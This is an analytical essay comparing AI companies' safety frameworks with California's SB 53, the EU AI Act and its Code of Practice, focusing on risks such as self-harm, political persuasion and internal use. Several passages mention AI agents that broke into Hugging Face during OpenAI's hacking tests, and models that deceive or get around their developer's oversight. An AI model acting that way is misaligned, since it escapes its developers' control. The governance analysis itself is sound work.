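Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes automated detection, user reports and action against accounts, and the company publishes figures alongside it. Such figures are hard to interpret as evidence, because if a company closes twice as many accounts as last year, it may have become better at catching people who break the rules, or twice as many people may have broken them.

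### OpenAI's Model Spec

The Model Spec governs the model's own behaviour, so it applies even when nobody is breaking a rule. It therefore covers self-harm better than a usage policy does. The 2025 versions tell the model not to encourage self-harm and not to flatter users.

The Spec is a weaker substitute for a rule on political persuasion. Its 2025 versions prohibit political content that exploits the characteristics of a particular person or group, but generally allow other persuasive political content. In the Oxford experiments, the AI persuaded people mainly by making many factual claims. A campaign chatbot that gave every voter the same long list of arguments could probably comply with the Spec, except where its claims were false.

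The Spec describes a target, and OpenAI doesn't promise that every model meets it. OpenAI does test for some of this behaviour before release. Its standard tests already covered suicide and self-harm, and in October 2025 it said it would add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies. But neither the Spec nor OpenAI's separate promise to treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a release sets a failure rate at which the company must delay a launch.

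### Anthropic's research on society

Anthropic studies whether its models' answers discriminate, how the models affect users emotionally and whether they are politically even-handed. By July 2026 it had also published six editions of its Economic Index, each based on millions of anonymised conversations. This is good evidence, and few companies publish anything like it.

Research doesn't by itself require a company to act, though. If the next Economic Index showed that companies had started using Claude to replace junior accountants, Anthropic would have learned something important but wouldn't be committed to acting on it.

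The research may also measure something related to the excluded risk instead of the risk itself. For example, a politically even-handed model helps the left and the right equally well, but it could still be extremely persuasive for whichever campaign uses it.

### The two compliance documents

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025), Anthropic was the first major AI company to detail how it would comply with California's SB 53. OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May.

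Both documents cover risks that the companies' better-known policies leave out. Anthropic's covers cyber offence, nuclear and radiological threats, and harmful manipulation, none of which has a threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic's December announcement didn't list manipulation, but its July 2026 overview includes it.

OpenAI's document assigns legal responsibility clearly. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for complying with California's law and OpenAI Ireland Limited for complying with the EU's code, with the Irish company's board overseeing the risks for EU purposes. A regulator can therefore tell which company to pursue, but not which person decides on a difficult release. For the details of that decision, OpenAI refers readers back to the Preparedness Framework. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that companies' frameworks sometimes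 lack clear decision authority.

OpenAI's document also bars the company from deploying a model until it has added enough safeguards to bring the remaining risk down to an acceptable level. If the risk is acceptable, OpenAI has to write down why, along with the foreseeable conditions that would make that reasoning no longer hold. This is useful because the company has to state in advance what would change its mind. But manipulation has no tiers, so outsiders can't tell what level of risk would be unacceptable.

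### Nathan Calvin's charge

Nathan Calvin of Encode AI included Anthropic's compliance document in a list of complaints about the company this autumn. According to thezvi, he called it a weaker alternative to the Responsible Scaling Policy and said it had no binding provisions on internal deployment.

The compliance document isn't "weaker" in every respect, because it covers more kinds of risk. The criticism about internal use is more serious. Anthropic's announcement describes capability tiers, safeguards, protection of model weights and responses to incidents, but doesn't mention internal use. That is consistent with the criticism, though the full document may cover internal use. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote a long reply to Calvin. According to thezvi's summary, he defended the compliance framework as necessary for flexibility, which sounds more like a reason to have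 few binding rules than a claim that such rules exist.

Calvin's charge is therefore plausible but not proven. SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to describe how the company assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, so omitting the subject would itself break the law. The likelier problem is a description so general that Anthropic could hardly violate it, such as "We consider risks from internal use." A sentence like "We complete a risk assessment before more than 100 employees use a new model" would bind the company, because somebody could check the dates. Sorting the full framework's sentences on internal use into these two kinds would settle the charge.

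When a company has two frameworks, California's fines apply to breaches of the one it publishes to comply with SB 53. Anthropic's promise to publish an analysis within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly higher risks is in its other document, which it calls voluntary. OpenAI's requirement for misalignment safeguards in large-scale internal deployment is also in a voluntary document, the Preparedness Framework. A lawyer might argue that OpenAI's legal document incorporates some of the Preparedness Framework's rules by referring to it, but that would be a harder case to make.

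Anthropic wrote in December 2025 that SB 53 keeps companies from quietly abandoning their transparency practices as competition grows. That protection applies to the compliance framework. Two months later, Anthropic openly dropped the commitment to pause from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which is voluntary. A company could weaken a voluntary policy with much less explanation than Anthropic gave.

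There is a reasonable case for keeping the documents separate, because lawyers would probably remove ambitious promises if every one exposed the company to fines. But a company could still put its basic rules on internal use in the legal document and leave its more experimental ideas in the voluntary one. METR's (2025) sample framework covers the models a company develops, sells or uses, and includes risk reports on internal use.

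### The EU's two lists of risks

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI gives developers a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter has a short list of risks that signatories must assess and a long list that they need only consider.

*Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a METR guide for AI company staff, gives the short list as CBRN, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The long list, in an appendix, covers risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Its examples include public mental health, privacy, discrimination, economic security, democratic processes, concentration of power and sexual images made without consent. The long list includes most of the harms that company frameworks leave out.

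The duty to "consider" a risk is real but limited. As Future of Life Institute's *Risk Identification* (2025) explains, signatories follow a structured process to compile a list of systemic risks, using information from outside the model and analysing the nature and sources of each risk. A company has to assess and manage a risk only if it concludes that the risk is systemic.

The AI Act's definition of systemic risk is more likely to cover gradual harms than most severity thresholds are. It takes account of a model's reach, so thousands of separate harms could count even if no single incident was large. But the risk must also be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. A company could argue that a much older chatbot might also agree with a suicidal user, so the risk is not systemic. Critics could answer that people trust a more capable model more and talk to it for longer.

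So far the long list seems to have made little difference to which risks companies cover. The four categories in OpenAI's legal document are the four on the short list, and Anthropic's categories are essentially the same. Neither company's public description explains why mental health, for example, didn't qualify. OpenAI's document is only a public summary of its EU framework, so the company may have given its reasons to the regulator.

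The code also seems to require measurable tiers for each of the four compulsory risks. OpenAI's summary gives none for manipulation, although it refers to "this risk tier" as if one existed. The full version may contain one. If it doesn't, the Commission has good reason to ask why.

Of the code's requirements, incident reporting covers the most harms that frameworks exclude. According to Kodama and Chen, signatories must report a serious incident within 10 days if it involves a person's death, and within 15 days if it involves serious harm to health or fundamental rights. One death is enough to require a report, whereas OpenAI's legal document uses a figure of more than 50 people. A company would presumably still dispute whether its model had contributed to a suicide, as OpenAI does in court. The report goes to the European AI Office, so the public might never see it.

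OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral have signed the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign but still has to comply with the AI Act. It must show in some other way that its measures are adequate, and it can expect more requests for information.

Of the laws discussed here, the AI Act gives regulators the strongest power to stop a release. From August 2026, the Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can require it to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

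Coverage of internal use is weaker. Under the *Code of Practice* (2025), signatories decide whether the risks are acceptable before they go ahead with developing, releasing or using a model. But the Act's definition of a general-purpose model, as quoted by Kodama and Chen, excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. OpenAI never intended to release the model that broke into Hugging Face, so the Act may not have covered it.

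### What California requires for internal use

SB 53 doesn't have that gap, because it applies to models that a developer has trained, whether or not it sells them. A large developer has four main duties that affect internal use:

- It must describe in its published framework how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from using its own models.
- It must follow that framework, or face a fine of up to $1 million per violation.
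- It must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses.
- It must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

OpenAI may have read the first duty narrowly. California's law covers catastrophic risk from internal use, "including" the risk that a model gets around oversight, but OpenAI's legal document covers internal models only for that one risk. A model could help a dishonest employee design a pathogen without getting around oversight, a risk that the law seems to cover and OpenAI's document seems to leave out.

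The public can't check the summaries. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, legislators removed assessments of internal models from what companies have to publish, and the summaries are confidential. Anthropic also described them as confidential when it endorsed the bill. Confidentiality makes sense because a detailed account of a model's dangerous abilities could help someone who wanted to steal it. But the summaries' value then depends on whether the state has people who can judge them, and on what those people do if one is alarming. SB 53 gives them no power to stop a company from using the model.

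The same analysis shows that amendments cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. The law's heaviest duties apply only to companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue, so one fine is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue for any of them. A company that committed many violations could pay more, and might worry more about the publicity than the money.

The Hugging Face breach may not have been a reportable incident. Nobody died, the agents didn't steal a model's weights, and the damage was far below the law's threshold for a catastrophe. The remaining category of reportable incident is a model using deception to subvert its developer's controls. Kodama and Chen note an exception for tests designed to elicit deception, but it probably wouldn't apply because OpenAI was testing the agents' ability to hack. The state would still have to show that the agents had deceived OpenAI and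 not just found an unguarded route to the internet.

According to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), the law holds developers to their own commitments but has no systematic way to check that they comply. The state therefore depends heavily on employees who speak up. SB 53 protects staff who work on risk and report a catastrophic danger, and California protects other employees who report violations of the law. Legislators removed contractors from the bill's whistleblower protections. That looks unfortunate after Anthropic's experience, because contractors might have been the first to notice that their chats had no bioweapon filter.

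A second weakness is that the companies write the rules they have to follow. The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* makes this complaint and argues that companies tend not to keep commitments that conflict with releasing a model. SB 53 increases the penalty for breaking a commitment, which gives companies a reason both to keep their commitments and to make them vaguer.

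### What is in force, due or voluntary

A company may mention all of these texts together, but in December 2026 they have very different legal force.

| Text | Status in December 2026 | Power to stop a release or internal use |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force; the Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models date from August 2026 | Release, yes; purely internal use, probably not |
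| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary to sign, but a way of complying with the Act | Signatories stop themselves if they judge a risk unacceptable |
| California's SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | None |
| New York's RAISE Act | Due on 1 January 2027 | None beyond California's approach, on Kodama and Chen's account |
| White House accord | Voluntary | None |

New York's RAISE Act will require developers to report incidents within 72 hours, rather than the 15 days California allows, and to write more detailed frameworks. Kodama and Chen consider the two laws otherwise quite similar, so a harm that is too small for California's law will probably be too small for New York's.

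Before relying on Illinois SB 315, readers should also check whether it is in force, which harms it covers, and whether it gives the state any power beyond collecting documents. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that American and international measures are converging on a few requirements, including a safety framework for "a set of severe harms", public disclosure of that framework and a risk assessment. Another law with these requirements would reinforce the existing approach without covering the harms that approach leaves out.

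Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. An outside auditor could be valuable for companies' internal use of their models, which the public sees least. But the accord is unenforceable, so a company that dismissed its auditor would face only embarrassment.

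Congress could also override some of these state laws. Anthropic shared a draft federal bill that would have overridden a good deal of state law. thezvi thought it was stronger than a rival bill in some ways and weaker in others, and wasn't convinced it was better than passing nothing. If a developer cites a state law as covering an excluded risk while lobbying to replace that law, it should explain whether the replacement would also cover the risk.

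### Four excluded risks against the five questions

Since January 2026, California's SB 243 has required operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol for dealing with suicidal thoughts, including referring users to crisis services, and to publish details of it. It also lets people sue if a violation injures them. Whether a general assistant like ChatGPT counts as a companion chatbot may depend on how a court interprets the definition's main criterion, which is whether the system can meet a user's social needs.

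The table applies the five questions mainly to OpenAI and Anthropic. For released weights it also takes in Meta.

| Question | Self-harm by users | Political persuasion | Internal use | Released weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which document? | Usage policies, Model Spec, SB 243 | Usage policies, both compliance documents, EU code | Both companies' voluntary frameworks, SB 53 | The developer's framework, EU AI Act |
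| Who is responsible? | Company safety teams; the chatbot's operator under SB 243 | Company safety teams; OpenAI Ireland Limited for OpenAI in the EU | Company leaders; OpenAI OpCo LLC for OpenAI in California | The original developer; rarely the person who modifies the model |
| What triggers action? | What a user writes, but no set rate of harm | A broken rule, but no published level of persuasive ability | A capability level, a finding of higher risk, or an incident | Tests before release; little afterwards |
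| Can it stop release or use? | Only if the company decides to | The EU could restrict a release | Only the company can | Yes before release, no for copies already downloaded |
| Is evidence published? | Some test results; OpenAI's first Community Safety Report is due in early 2027 | Very little about persuasive ability | Anthropic's Risk Reports; state summaries are confidential | Some safety reports, not always with fine-tuned versions |

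More documents address self-harm than any of the other excluded risks, but none sets a test result that would require a developer to delay a release. The EU might receive a report, but only after someone had been harmed. SB 243 comes closest to a rule that applies in advance, but an operator can have a protocol and still release a new model that follows it less reliably.

Of these texts, only the EU code has developers assess persuasion risk because a government expects it. The AI Act also bans systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions in ways likely to cause significant harm. A chatbot that openly argues for a candidate with many mostly accurate facts might be far more persuasive than any canvasser without breaking that ban. Outside Europe, the developer's own rules mostly determine whether and how a campaign can use such a chatbot.

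The gap for internal use is in enforcement. OpenAI and Anthropic have written fairly demanding rules for their own staff, but mainly in documents or announcements that California can't readily enforce. They seem to promise less in the documents it can enforce. No regulator in the table can order a company to stop using a model it hasn't released.

A developer that releases a model's weights has to take its precautions before publication. SB 53 requires a company to describe how it secures its unreleased weights, but published weights can't be secured. The EU code asks signatories to tell downstream companies and users how to report serious incidents, and those reports might at least alert a developer that someone had found a dangerous way to modify its model. Meta has promised to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 but hasn't signed the code.
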